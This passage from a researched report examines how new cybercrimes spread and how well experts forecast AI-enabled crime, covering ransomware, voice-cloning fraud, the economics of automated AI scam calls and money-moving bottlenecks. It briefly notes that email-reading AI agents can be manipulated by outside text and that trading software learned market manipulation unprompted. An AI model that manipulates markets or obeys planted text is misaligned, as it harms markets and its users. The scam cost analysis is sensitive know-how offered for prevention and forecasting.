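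Covert mining on hacked servers continued because a server runs all day, while a website visitor leaves after a minute or two. SonicWall, another security company, reported a record of about 1 billion attempts at covert mining in 2023. These companies count attempts that their own products block, so the counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, but they show that the crime did not end in 2019.

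Premium-rate dialler fraud died out. In the 1990s, most home computers connected to the internet by phoning a provider through a modem. A dialler program quietly hung up and called an expensive number instead, and the fraudster took a share of the charge. In the first well-known case, in the winter of 1996–97, websites offering free pornography gave visitors a "viewer" that reconnected them through Moldova at more than $2 a minute. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, won refunds of more than $2 million for tens of thousands of people.

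Diallers made money from the first day because the telephone company collected it through bills that most customers paid without much thought. Relying on phone bills also made the crime vulnerable, because regulators could change the billing rules. In 2003 Germany capped the price of such calls, made phone companies cut them off after an hour and required every dialler to be registered. Meanwhile households were moving to broadband, which does not dial a number. By the end of the decade the method had few targets left in rich countries.

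A similar method returned in 2010, when the first malicious Android apps sent premium-rate text messages from victims' phones. Offenders had found another device that could run up a phone bill on its own. An extinct method can therefore help forecasters when a new product recreates the conditions it depended on.

### How the delays compare

| Crime | First known case | Thousands of cases | Delay | What made it pay | Growth | What slowed or ended it |
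|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1994 | 1995 (for money, about 2001) | About 1 year (about 7) | Unchecked AOL accounts, later mass email | FBI complaints: 16,594 in 2015, 323,972 in 2021, 191,561 in 2025 | Complaints have fallen since 2021, but losses have not |
| Ransomware | 1989 | 2013 | 24 years | Cryptocurrency and networks of infected computers | FBI complaints: 1,402 in 2014, 3,729 in 2021, 3,611 in 2025 | Level since 2021, after police action against gangs |
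| Business email compromise | 2010 | By 2015 | About 5 years | Bank transfers and borrowed accounts | FBI losses: $275 million in 2015, $3.05 billion in 2025 | Complaints nearly level since 2018; the FBI and banks freeze some transfers |
| Covert mining | 2011 | 2017 | About 6 years | Monero and Coinhive | Symantec blocks: 16 million in 2017, 69 million in 2018 | Monero's price fell in 2018 and Coinhive closed in 2019; it later revived on servers |
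| Dialler fraud | 1996 | 1996–97 | Under 1 year | Telephone billing | No consistent series | Broadband and new billing rules |

Long delays are common in this record, but dialler fraud and the teenage version of phishing had almost none. Offenders could collect the proceeds from the start, through phone bills in dialler fraud and as free internet time in this kind of phishing. Ransomware and covert mining grew only once offenders had a practical way to turn access to a computer into money. The growth was then sudden, as CryptoLocker brought in tens of millions of dollars in two months and covert mining rose fourfold in one year.

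Business email compromise fits this explanation less well. The income was available from the beginning, and the delay came from the time fraudsters took to find a story that worked on almost any company. A forecaster watching only for new technology would have seen no sign of the crime in 2013.

In these five cases, the delays did not shrink as more people went online. The two crimes with the shortest delays began in the mid-1990s, while the two that began in 2010 and 2011 took five or six years. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, though. The dates are also less firm than they look in the table, since most would change if the threshold were tens of thousands of cases instead of thousands.

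### What the record leaves out

This section covers these five crimes because people noticed them, which biases the record. Three of the five are still common in much the same form, but this does not mean a new method has a 60 percent chance of lasting, because most failed attempts left no complaint, court case or security report. To estimate how often new methods succeed, a forecaster would also need a list of failures, and nobody has one. Hammocks and colleagues count only methods that last, so a database that followed their rule would also omit the failures and could not show what makes a method fail.

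Official categories have a similar effect, because a crime that rises and falls within two years can be over before anyone creates a category for it. The FBI's long table of crime types for 2018 has separate rows for charity fraud and gambling but does not include covert mining, although 2018 was the height of the boom.

Hindsight also makes the delays look long, because researchers start from successful crimes and search backwards for their earliest precursor. People remember Popp's 1989 disk as the first ransomware because ransomware later became important. Similarly, a 2011 service called Bitcoin Plus offered website owners browser mining much like Coinhive's, and few people would mention it today if Coinhive had not succeeded.

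Another bias works in the opposite direction. The table omits any method that was first tried in, say, 2015 but will not become common until 2035, because nobody can identify it yet. Omitting such methods makes the average delay look too short. Five cases are too few to show which of the two biases is larger.

The recorded date of a crime's first case can depend on who wrote it down. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* dates the word "phishing" to 1996. *Exploring Historical and Emerging Phishing Techniques and Mitigating the Associated Security Risks* (2015) treats the program AOHell mainly as a tool for creating fake accounts, and describes the theft of passwords in chat rooms as a separate attack. Rekouche, who wrote AOHell, shows in an account published only in 2011 that the program did both and had the word "phishing" on its screens in 1995. Rekouche traces the password trick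 to 1994. Most offenders never publish an account, so the first case of a crime is often earlier than the first known one.

### Should AI shorten the delay?

AOHell is the closest precedent for what AI might do. A few people already knew the trick, and the program let anyone who could follow instructions perform it. Within a year, the attacks had gone from the work of a handful of people to numbering in the thousands. Generative AI could plausibly have the same effect on crimes that are rare because they take skill or patience, and more quickly, because offenders no longer have to wait for somebody to write the program.

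AI may also reduce the money needed to start a new type of crime, by doing some of the work of programmers and translators. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, analyses cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. In a post about the paper on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they compare running a gang to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", because a gang cannot raise venture capital and has to pay for new products out of its profits.

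The history of ransomware is the best argument against expecting AI to greatly shorten the delay before a new type of crime spreads. Extortionists had a published design from 1996, and competent programmers could have written the code. With today's AI models, they could have written better ransomware, but they would still have had to collect payment by methods that a company could block or trace. AI shortens a delay only if it can supply what is missing, and for ransomware it mostly could not.

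Criminals now have cryptocurrency and markets for stolen data and hired help. An offender who uses AI for extortion, for example, can collect payment through the same channels that ransomware gangs use. New online crimes should therefore become common faster than ransomware did, even if AI contributes nothing. If several of them spread quickly after 2023, that alone would not prove that AI was the cause. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare new crimes that use AI with new crimes from the same period that do not.

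It seems reasonable to guess that a new AI crime that can use existing ways of collecting money will take off between a few months and about three years after its first case. Business email compromise and covert mining took five or six years because the scammers had to find a story that fooled victims and the miners had to wait for a currency worth mining. If a crime still lacks a way to make money, the number of years since its first case is a poor guide to when it will take off. Ransomware, for example, looked like a failed idea for most of its first two decades.

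## What decides whether a new crime stays rare or becomes common?

Ransomware and covert mining show that a new crime can lack something it needs for years and then grow suddenly. A forecaster has to work out what is missing while the crime is still rare. *Silicon den*, the paper that treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship, offers the most systematic method for this. Anderson and colleagues, who presented the paper at a workshop on the economics of information security in June 2021, suggest that their approach "may help predict the likely success of new types of cybercrime".

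### Six steps in the growth of a fraud

Anderson and colleagues divide the growth of a crime into six steps: enabling infrastructure, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, the absence of defenders, and saturation. One of their examples is advance-fee fraud, in which a swindler promises the victim a fortune but first asks for a smaller payment, supposedly to cover taxes, legal fees or a bribe. The MIT Press Reader's *A Brief History of the Internet’s Favorite Scam* traces it back to at least the 19th century. The best-known modern version is the email from someone claiming to be a Nigerian prince.

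Enabling infrastructure is whatever has to exist before anyone can commit the crime. Swindlers who worked by letter needed a postal service and a way to receive money. Those who worked by email relied on free email accounts and money transfer services that paid out cash in another country.

The barriers to entry (the skill, money and contacts a newcomer needs) were low in this fraud, because a beginner could copy somebody else's story and send it from an internet café. The pathway to scale, or how to get from ten victims to ten thousand, was to send more email, and each extra message cost very little.

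The bottleneck was writing back to people who replied. Each exchange took a person days or weeks, and most of those who replied gave up before paying. In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that this is why the stories are so absurd. A plausible story would attract thousands of replies from people who would become suspicious only after the swindler had spent hours on them, while an absurd one puts them off at the start (Schneier on Security, *Far-Fetched Scams Separate the Gullible from Everyone Else*, 2012).

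Few people were in a position to stop the swindlers. Swindler and victim usually lived in different countries, and a single loss was often too small for the police in either to pursue. Some victims kept quiet because they thought they had been helping to move stolen money.

A crime reaches saturation when it runs out of victims, resources or profit. The Nigerian prince story became a joke, and few people fall for a story that everybody knows. Swindlers then kept asking for an advance fee but changed the story to lottery wins, inheritances and romances. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a prediction of saturation applies to one story or to the whole method, because a story stops working much sooner.

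### Why most stolen cards were never used

Turning stolen data into money is the best-documented obstacle. In late 2013, thieves took the numbers of 40 million credit and debit cards from the American retailer Target in under three weeks. Krebs on Security (2014), a news site on computer crime, estimated that criminals managed to sell and use only 1 to 3 million of them before banks cancelled the rest. By that estimate, a forecaster who assumed every stolen card would be used for fraud would have overestimated the number by a factor of at least 13.

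The estimate is rough because it rests on interviews with three banks, which found fraud on 3 to 7 percent of the cards reported to them as stolen. But even if it is far off, most of the cards went unused. The median price of a stolen Target card fell from $35.70 to $18 in two months. Krebs on Security put the thieves' likely income at $53.7 million, or about $1.34 per stolen card. Smaller banks and credit unions spent an estimated $200 million replacing 21.8 million cards, nearly four times the thieves' likely income.

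The case also shows that the six steps are hard to separate. Most of the cards went unused partly because of a bottleneck, since spending money on a million cards takes many people, and partly because of defenders, since banks cancelled the cards quickly. The figures do not show which had the larger effect. The difference matters for a forecast about AI because software might replace some of the people but would not stop a bank from cancelling a card.

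### A bottleneck has to be hard to replace

On 11 November 2008 two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian firm that rented out servers, after a *Washington Post* investigation into its customers. Criminals had been using McColo's servers to control six large botnets, networks of infected computers that sent spam. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) cites reports from the time that spam fell to as little as a third of its previous volume.

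*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had already returned to its pre-shutdown volume. The spammers had depended heavily on one company, but they could rent servers from another.

Even at first, the effect on ordinary users was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. Clayton examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. At customer domains where the provider rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, these rejections fell from as many as 900,000 on some days to about 50,000. The spam that vanished was disproportionately the kind that simple filters already caught.

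Anyone using the six steps therefore needs to find out how many criminals depend on a supplier and how long they would take to replace it. Payment was a much tighter bottleneck for ransomware gangs than servers were for spammers, because the gangs had no good substitute until cryptocurrency.

### Cheap attacks and tedious work

Rented denial-of-service attacks are a good example of saturation. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, which can also hit a home internet connection, to people with no technical skill. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, say that an attack of the kind aimed at Britain's Labour Party before the 2019 election costs a few pounds. Almost anyone can afford one, but few people want to knock somebody offline, and many who do are online game players with a grudge against an opponent. Lower prices would therefore not attract many more customers,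 whereas cheaper phone calls gave the swindler many more people worth calling.

Running a booter is also dull. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues held eleven interview sessions with people who ran these services and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 criminal forums. The operators spent most of their time on maintenance. They replaced servers that hosting companies had shut down, dealt with customers' complaints and juggled payment accounts. When a service stopped working, its customers soon went to a competitor. One operator gave up after almost a year, having "lost all motivation".

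This work limits growth. A booter that suddenly becomes popular can fail because its operators cannot keep up, and new operators often prefer to resell the capacity of an established service. One operator said that 70 percent of the attack power on offer came from other sites. Free tools do not remove this work. When somebody leaked Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, many would-be thieves found it too hard to use, and others made money by setting it up for them.

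Collier and colleagues conclude that repeated shutdowns may do more good than their reputation suggests, even when the services come back, because each one makes running a service more tedious and may persuade some operators to quit. This is plausible, but their interviews covered only English-speaking booter operators, who mostly seem to have been hobbyists. Boredom matters less in an organised gang that pays its workers, and not at all if the gang holds them captive.

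They also report that operators generally lacked the skill to automate the work. They wrote this in 2021, before AI could write a working maintenance script on request. Maintenance may now be one of the more important things AI can do for criminals, although it gets much less attention than voice cloning. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, have since studied how far cybercriminals have adopted AI assistants and agents.

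### A telephone scam with no human callers

Suppose a gang wants to run a telephone scam in which software makes every call, talks to the victim and asks for the money. Checking this scheme against the six steps can show where it would get stuck.

The infrastructure for AI phone scams already exists. For customer service, businesses can already buy voice agents, which are AI systems that hold a conversation by phone. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) summarises research on scam versions, including ViKing, a test system that joins a language model to synthetic speech and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates.

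AI's clearest effect is to lower the barriers to entry. The gang no longer needs persuasive callers who are fluent in the victim's language, and it needs little money. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer service calls, and three leading agents cost between 19 and 21 cents a call. The 20 cents in the earlier invented example is therefore realistic, and ten thousand calls would cost about $2,000.

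Scaling up is harder because the agents often fail. Individual agents completed 17 to 45 percent of the calls in that test, and 29 percent overall. They completed 56 percent of calls with two requests but only 24 percent of calls with four. Some mistook a broadcast in the background for the caller. In an easier test two months earlier, *VAmoS Bench* (2026), agents completed 63 percent of calls on average.

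These failure rates are probably not enough to stop the scam. Suppose the software persuades victims only 29 percent as often as the human swindler in the earlier example, who succeeded with one call in a hundred. It then succeeds about once in 345 calls, and the loss at which a 20-cent call breaks even is

0.20 ÷ 0.0029 ≈ $69

The break-even amount was $20 with perfect software and $500 with a human caller. So even unreliable software makes it profitable to call many people a human caller would have ignored. A real gang might do better than the test's 29 percent, because a swindler steers the conversation and a customer service agent does not. It might also do worse, because the customers in the test wanted the call to succeed.

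A gang can also split the work, using software for the early conversations and people once money is involved. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from compounds that run romance-baiting scams, which combine a fake relationship with a fake investment. It suggests the split might come after the trust-building stage, which takes most of the labour and is most suited to automation. The compounds still depended on trafficked or coerced workers, each handling dozens of conversations at once. These workers cost a gang little, which may weaken the incentive to replace them.

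Herley argues that swindlers tell absurd stories to put off sceptics, who would waste their time. If he is right and software takes over the long conversations, swindlers will no longer need to put sceptics off. Advance-fee frauds should then become more plausible, and their victims should include more cautious people.

### Where the money gets stuck

Criminals who automate scam calls still need a way to collect the money. Collier and Clayton describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who took £6,000 in a week in 2020 with a fake gift voucher site. Police found that the teenager owned 197 PayPal accounts, which had received £323,000, an average of about £1,640 each. The website was easy to build, but the teenager also needed many accounts, a standard precaution because payment companies notice large sums. Larger operations pay specialists to move the money, such as the Chinese-speaking brokers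 who launder the takings of scam companies.

A sum shows how much this can matter. In the invented town, cheap calls raised the number of people the swindler could persuade from 100 to 700. Suppose the swindler also has 20 bank accounts to receive the money, and banks close each one after 10 payments. The number of completed frauds is then

min(victims persuaded, payments the accounts can take)

Before automation, the number of frauds was min(100, 200) = 100, limited by the swindler's time. After automation, it is min(700, 200) = 200, limited by the number of accounts. Fraud therefore doubles rather than rising sevenfold, and better calling software would not increase it further. To reach 700, the swindler would need 50 more accounts.

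AI might loosen this limit too, for example by helping criminals forge the documents that banks require to open an account. Gangs can also tell victims to pay in cryptocurrency, which avoids the receiving account but requires the victim to buy some first. Progress in either method would matter more to a forecaster than another improvement in synthetic voices.

### Who stands in the way of the calls?

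Telephone companies can block numbers that make thousands of short calls, as a fully automated scam does. But filtering reduces the number of calls that get through more than it reduces the profit from each call. Even if a blocked call cost the gang as much as a completed one, filters would have to stop about 86 percent of calls to raise the break-even loss from $69 back to $500. In practice a blocked call costs almost nothing, because the software never has to speak, so the calls that do get through remain worth making. Filters can limit the volume of calls only while the gang cannot easily get new numbers.

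Another defence is to warn the victim during the call, before any payment. Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026), in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, trained and tested models that predict at each turn of a conversation whether a scam call is heading towards the theft of information or of money. A phone or a bank could use these predictions to decide when to warn the victim. The 5,645 calls in their data were synthetic and in Chinese, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in calls to real victims, or against scammers who know about it.

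Businesses are also putting voice agents on their own phone lines, so an automated scam call may be answered by another AI. In *VAmoS Bench*, such agents resisted a caller posing as a bank employee in 32 of 33 calls, but they passed only 11 of 33 when the caller tried to get a customer's name or address.

Laws alone do less than they might to keep a new crime rare. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap*, a review of the rules on cyber fraud, trafficking and money laundering, concludes that the main problem is enforcement, not a lack of laws. That remains true when a gang uses AI to call victims from abroad.

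Public awareness is the most likely cause of saturation. People who receive several scam calls a week stop answering unknown numbers, which also hurts honest callers. Nobody has measured how quickly convincing AI callers would make people stop answering. *Can You Tell It's AI?* points out that studies of automated scams mainly measured success rates, costs and ways around AI safeguards, rather than how people perceive the voices. Advance-fee fraud suggests that awareness will make particular stories, such as the grandchild in jail, stop working well before telephone scams as a whole do.

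### Can the six steps predict anything?

Anderson and colleagues worked from case studies and say their approach explains failures as well as successes. But successful crimes are more likely to be recorded than failed ones, as in the five histories, so the list may include conditions that failed crimes also met.

Someone applying the six steps to business email compromise in 2010 would probably have predicted rapid growth, but criminals took about five years to find a story that worked on most companies. In hindsight, it is easy to classify the missing story under "pathways to scale". Like the checklists for suitable targets, the six steps also have no weights, and they give no dates.

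Collier and Clayton argue that most of the recent innovations in cybercrime were shifts in volume, bait or business model, while the underlying technology changed little, and that most cybercriminals mainly learn the skills of running a small business. They wrote in 2022, before generative AI was in wide use, but their account fits the telephone scam well because its hard parts are commercial.

Unlike start-ups, criminals have no investors, but that may not make them slower than honest firms to adopt AI. A reader of the Light Blue Touchpaper post about the paper argued that most legitimate businesses also began without outside money until about 30 years ago. Investors have also already paid to develop the voice agents, so a gang only has to rent them. Lack of capital would slow a gang that wanted to train its own model, but hardly one that spends $2,000 on calls.

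Criminals can't take each other to court, so anyone who buys a scam tool from a stranger risks being cheated. Forums partly make up for this by tracking sellers' reputations and offering escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received the goods. Lusthaus also describes online marketplaces where offenders meet and trade. AI may reduce the need for trust too, because a scammer who replaces ten callers with software has ten fewer accomplices who could steal the takings or talk to the police.

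A fair test would apply the six steps to a crime before anyone knows how it turns out. For automated telephone scams, the steps imply that calls will increase faster than losses and that gangs will pay more for each account they use to receive the money. If losses instead grow as fast as calls while the price of accounts stays flat, moving the money was not what limited the scams.

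## What have experts predicted about AI crime, and how accurate were they?

Experts have published forecasts of AI crime since about 2018, so some can now be checked. The most detailed came from a workshop that researchers at University College London (UCL) ran in February 2019, reported in *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020). The workshop's first choice has held up very well, but the workshop missed one of the most visible criminal uses of AI. The organisers' notes on a different crime help to explain why.

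### The UCL workshop

The two-day workshop had 31 delegates. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including the Home Office and the National Crime Agency, and seven from companies. Most worked in Britain. The organisers had collected possible crimes beforehand from research papers, news reports and fiction, and the delegates could add their own. The delegates looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034, and could include conduct that was still legal, because the organisers assumed that laws would adapt.

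In small groups, the delegates gave each crime four ratings. Harm meant damage to victims or society. Profit meant how far the crime would achieve the offender's aim, which might be making money, spreading terror or ruining a reputation. Achievability meant whether the technology was ready and within a criminal's reach. The fourth rating, which Caldwell and colleagues confusingly call "defeatability", was higher for crimes that would be harder to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

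For each rating, a group had a board with 16 squares in seven columns, which held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares. The delegates wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them around until the worst were on the right and the mildest on the left. This simplified form of Q-sorting is quick because a group only has to agree on the extremes, not on whether a crime in the middle is ninth or tenth. But the ratings are relative, so a group that thought five crimes catastrophic could still put only one of them in the last column.

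The organisers then scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results and rescaled them so that the average crime rated 0 on each question. They combined the four ratings like this:

threat = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad it would be. The formula takes the smaller sum, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

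In an example with invented numbers, delegates rate cloned-voice fraud 1.0 for achievability and 0.6 for difficulty of defeat, which sum to 1.6, and 0.5 for harm and 0.8 for profit, which sum to 1.3. The threat score is the lower sum, 1.3. They rate the theft of a military robot −1.2 for achievability and 0.3 for difficulty of defeat, which sum to −0.9, and 1.5 for harm and 0.9 for profit, which sum to 2.4, so its score is −0.9. The fraud ranks well above the theft, even though the theft would do far more damage.

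This is a reasonable way to rank worries, but the score is not a probability, and it hides how much crimes differ in harm. A crime that costs its victims a thousand times more than another may sit only one column further to the right. Caldwell and colleagues admit they did not know how to weight the four ratings and call their approach "only broadly indicative".

"AI-enabled future crime" counts 18 categories of crime but describes 20. Six ranked high. The eight in the middle included data poisoning, attack drones, hacking that uses machine learning, and "snake oil", meaning worthless products sold as AI. The bottom six were exploiting the biases of algorithms, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking and forgery.

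The delegates had good reasons for some of the low rankings. Burglar robots would crawl through letterboxes to fetch keys, but the delegates thought a cage on the letterbox would stop them, and car thieves were already getting keys with a pole and a hook. Forgery ranked last because AI could not produce a physical painting that would get past a gallery. That was a good argument about paintings, but the category also covered music, which needs no physical object.

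### How the top six have fared

| Threat | How the delegates rated it | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High on all four questions, first overall | Happened |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Achievable and very harmful, but easy to stop | Open |
| Tailored phishing | Profitable, achievable and hard to stop, with harm just above average | Happened, effect on success rates unclear |
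| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Harmful, profitable and hard to stop, but harder to achieve | Open |
| Large-scale blackmail | Profitable and hard to stop, but average harm and hard to achieve | Partly |
| AI-written fake news | Above average on everything except profit | Happened, but often not a crime |

The most accurate prediction was that criminals would use AI to impersonate people. *Cybercrime and Artificial Intelligence* (Velasco, 2022) describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive and obtained $243,000. In January 2020 others copied a company director's voice and got a bank branch manager in the United Arab Emirates to hand over $35 million. By March 2025 there were enough cases for researchers and officials to discuss in detail at a British workshop on AI and crime. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* mentions bank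 transfers obtained through deepfake video, and reports losses of tens of millions of pounds in some of the workshop's cases.

The UCL delegates rated impersonation lower for profit than for any other criterion because they expected individuals to be easier victims than institutions. Velasco's two early cases didn't fit that expectation, since both involved companies. But large losses are more likely to make the news, so individuals may still be the more common target.

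They also worried that people would dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. This had probably already happened in Gabon. In late 2018 the government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months. Many people took it for a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup. The video was probably genuine, according to *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 report by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency, Europol.

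For phishing, the delegates expected AI to write a different message for each victim and to learn which wording worked. Criminals now use AI for phishing, and *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists it among the areas where AI-enabled crime is most clearly accelerating. It is harder to establish whether tailoring has raised the success rate. The FBI's complaint figures show fewer phishing reports but larger losses since 2021, which is consistent with better-targeted messages but also with several other explanations.

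The blackmail forecast described software that would search social media, emails or hard drives for embarrassing secrets and write a threat to suit each victim. The delegates doubted that criminals could manage it, because it meant combining several AI techniques. That is less of an obstacle now that one general-purpose model can read the documents and write the threats. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), its yearly assessment of online crime, reports that cases of sexual extortion continue to spike. This is only weak evidence of the crime the delegates described, because the finding concerns the sexual exploitation of children, and an offender who already holds a compromising picture does not need software to find a secret.

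The technology for AI-written fake news was already emerging when the workshop forecast it. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its makers considered too dangerous to release. It is now very easy to produce false articles by machine. It is hard to judge whether this was an accurate forecast of crime, because lying about politics is legal in many countries.

The two open cases both depend on machines that act in the physical world. The delegates imagined attackers causing power cuts or traffic gridlock by interfering with the AI that controls electricity or traffic. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol give a harmless example, an artist who made Google Maps report a nonexistent traffic jam in February 2020. A Europol report on robots from December 2025 still treated the use of driverless cars as weapons as a scenario for 2035. Both forecasts run to 2034, so neither can be judged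 wrong yet.

The delegates' predictions were most accurate for crimes where AI improved a familiar deception and criminals already had a working method for the rest. Fraudsters who cloned voices could use the same kind of bank transfers that business email fraudsters had used for years. A driverless car would be less useful to a terrorist. Caldwell and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to override its safety systems, which takes more skill than driving an ordinary car into a crowd. However, driverless cars would let one person carry out several attacks at once.

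### What the list left out

The most instructive entry, AI-assisted stalking, is near the bottom of the list. It covered using AI to follow somebody through social media or their phone, along with related abuse by partners. The delegates rated its harm as low. Caldwell and colleagues explain that the delegates saw such crimes as "inherently focused on single individuals", with no real scope for operating at scale, but did not consider them mild.

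This confuses the number of victims one offender can reach with the total number of victims. A gang that defrauds 10,000 people and 10,000 jealous partners who each stalk one person produce the same number of victims, but the partners are harder to deal with because the police can't stop them all with one arrest. Domestic abuse is common and has always followed this pattern of many offenders with few victims each. A cheap, simple tool could multiply this kind of crime by adding offenders, rather than by giving each one more victims.

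Because of the scoring formula, this mistake gave stalking a low rank. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the delegates gave stalking 0.9 for achievability, 0.7 for difficulty of defeat, −1.0 for harm and −0.8 for profit. The first two ratings add up to 1.6 and the last two to −1.8. The score is the lower sum, −1.8, which is close to the bottom. If the delegates had rated the combined harm to all likely victims at 1.2, the second sum and the score would both be 0.4, which is above average. How easy the crime is to commit doesn't affect the score in either case.

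The same reasoning may explain a larger omission, as fake sexual images of private people had no category of their own among the 20. Under impersonation, the delegates discussed calls to elderly parents, requests for access to secure systems and fake videos of public figures. The organisers had collected an example of blackmail with a deepfake video, but the video was a way to get money.

The threat was already known in 2019. Deepfakes had become famous at the end of 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of actresses and singers. In the same month as the workshop, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) warned in *Artificial Intelligence Crime* that people could use synthetic pornography to harass victims. Even specialists who saw the problem tended to set it aside. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol wrote in 2020 that there were "surprisingly few reported examples"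 of malicious deepfakes apart from non-consensual pornography, which people were already making.

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse were also missing as a category, and Europol now reports that their production is rising.

Caldwell and colleagues accept that current worries, such as election interference and disinformation, shaped the discussion. Their breakdown of delegates has no category for charities or victims' organisations, whose staff might have objected to the reasoning about single individuals. That is a guess, though, and a few different delegates might not have changed the averages.

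The list also had no category for manipulating AI agents, a more excusable omission because hardly anyone used them in 2019. The nearest entries were data poisoning and the disruption of AI-controlled systems, which the delegates rated as hard to achieve. They thought disruption would usually require detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. That reason no longer holds, because an agent that reads its owner's email takes in text from anyone who writes to that address.

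### Other early forecasts

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published a year before the UCL workshop, Miles Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They also expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems, which came closer than the UCL list to predicting the manipulation of AI agents. These expectations have mostly held up, but they were so broad that they would have been hard to get wrong. For example, a single gang using AI to send more spam would count as expanding an existing threat.

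King and colleagues worked from published research instead of a meeting. In October 2017 they searched five databases for each area of crime in a standard English criminal law handbook. They kept threats that were plausible with existing technology, depended on AI and were already punishable under domestic law. Several of their findings have proved accurate, including fake pornography used for harassment and the automation of spear phishing. In an earlier experiment, personalised phishing had been about four times as successful as generic phishing, but it took too much labour to use widely.

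The review reported no significant results for nine areas of crime, including money laundering, conspiracy and criminal damage. This shows only that academics had not written about AI's role in them. The lack of a forecast for money laundering is unfortunate, because criminals who automate phone scams still have to move the money. The review did cover robots that torture prisoners and whether sex robots encourage rape, because academics had discussed both.

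King and colleagues were sceptical that chatbots could manipulate one person over a long period, given what chatbots could do at the time. They thought software would find susceptible people and a human, perhaps with software's help, would then win their confidence. This was accurate in 2019, but by 2025 the cases at the British workshop included multilingual chatbots that managed several romance-scam victims at once. The forecast that software and humans would divide the work has held up better than the doubt about what chatbots could do.

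They also reported a simulation in which trading software learned to manipulate a market by placing false orders, without being told to. It tried such orders while exploring possible actions and repeated them because they were profitable. Criminal law usually requires intent, which raises the question of whom to prosecute if software does this in a real market.

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol combined their own research with a workshop in March 2020. They separated documented uses of AI from future uses for which there was no evidence, which makes their forecasts much easier to check. Among the future uses, they wrote that GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had released in June 2020, could be "the next deepfake" in its impact, more than two years before ChatGPT made such models famous. They also described distress calls in which a cloned voice convinces the victim that a friend is stranded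 without money. This resembles the grandparent fraud in which investigators now suspect voice cloning is used.

Other parts look less impressive. The experts thought ransomware might use AI to choose its targets and spread by itself, with devastating results, and that criminals would "soon" get insect-sized drones that recognise a face and kill. They gave no date for either prediction.

In a comparable UCL exercise, *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on cryptocurrency fraud and held a day-and-a-half meeting of experts. Government and company reports covered 14 types of fraud that the academic papers had missed, and more than half of the academic papers did not fully define the frauds they discussed. The experts ranked pump-and-dump schemes, in which swindlers talk up the price of an asset and then sell it, among the most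 profitable and feasible threats but the least harmful. As with stalking, where such schemes place in an overall ranking depends heavily on how the organisers combine the ratings.

### Robots, drones and vehicles to 2035

Europol's Innovation Lab published its report on unmanned systems on 8 December 2025. Riehle (2026) explains in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* that the Lab identified 2022 as the turning point when organised crime began using them in the air, on the ground and under water. Europol calls this "crime-at-a-distance" and thinks police have fallen well behind in their ability to counter it.

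The date should probably not be taken too literally. By 2018 a British gang had gone to jail for flying drugs into prisons by drone, and King and colleagues reported in 2019 that American authorities had already seized remote-controlled submarines built to carry cocaine. The range of uses may have changed in 2022. Drone pilots now also advertise their services to criminals online, according to Hart in *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035*.

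Europol's scenarios for 2035 go much further. In them, criminals hijack care robots to spy on families or groom children, and turn hacked vehicles into weapons. Gangs fight over territory with swarms of drones carrying homemade explosives, and crowds of people who have lost their jobs attack robots in the street. A Europol spokesperson said the agency "can't predict the future" and wanted to describe plausible scenarios that help people make decisions now.

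Two roboticists gave Hart a more cautious view. Martim Brandão of King's College London said that hacking of home robots is plausible because there are many of them and they depend on the internet, and that similar incidents have already happened. Brandão was less confident about terrorist attacks with scavenged drones or violence against machines, and knew of no evidence for them. Giovanni Luca Masala of the University of Kent said that adoption of the machines also depends on cost, the market and whether manufacturers can mass-produce them.

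Masala's point suggests a way to test the care-robot scenario, which is to treat it as a prediction about what happens if such robots become common. A forecaster could track sales and count hijackings per thousand robots in use. If few households own a care robot in 2035, a lack of hijackings would not count against the prediction. Drones are already common, so a lack of swarm attacks by 2035 would count more heavily against Europol's prediction.

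Brandão also objected that Europol had considered how criminals might exploit the weaknesses of home robots but not how police forces might. Europol forecasts crime for police forces, so it is perhaps unlikely to include them among the potential offenders.

### Forecasts that are still running

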